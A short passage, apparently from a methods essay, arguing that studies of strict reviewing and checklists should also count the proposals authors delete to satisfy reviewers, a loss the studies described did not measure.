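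The trial should also count the proposals that authors delete. An author can satisfy a strict reviewer by removing an idea, and a study that counted only over-claims would record this as a success. None of the studies of checklists and editing described here measured how many proposals were lost this way.
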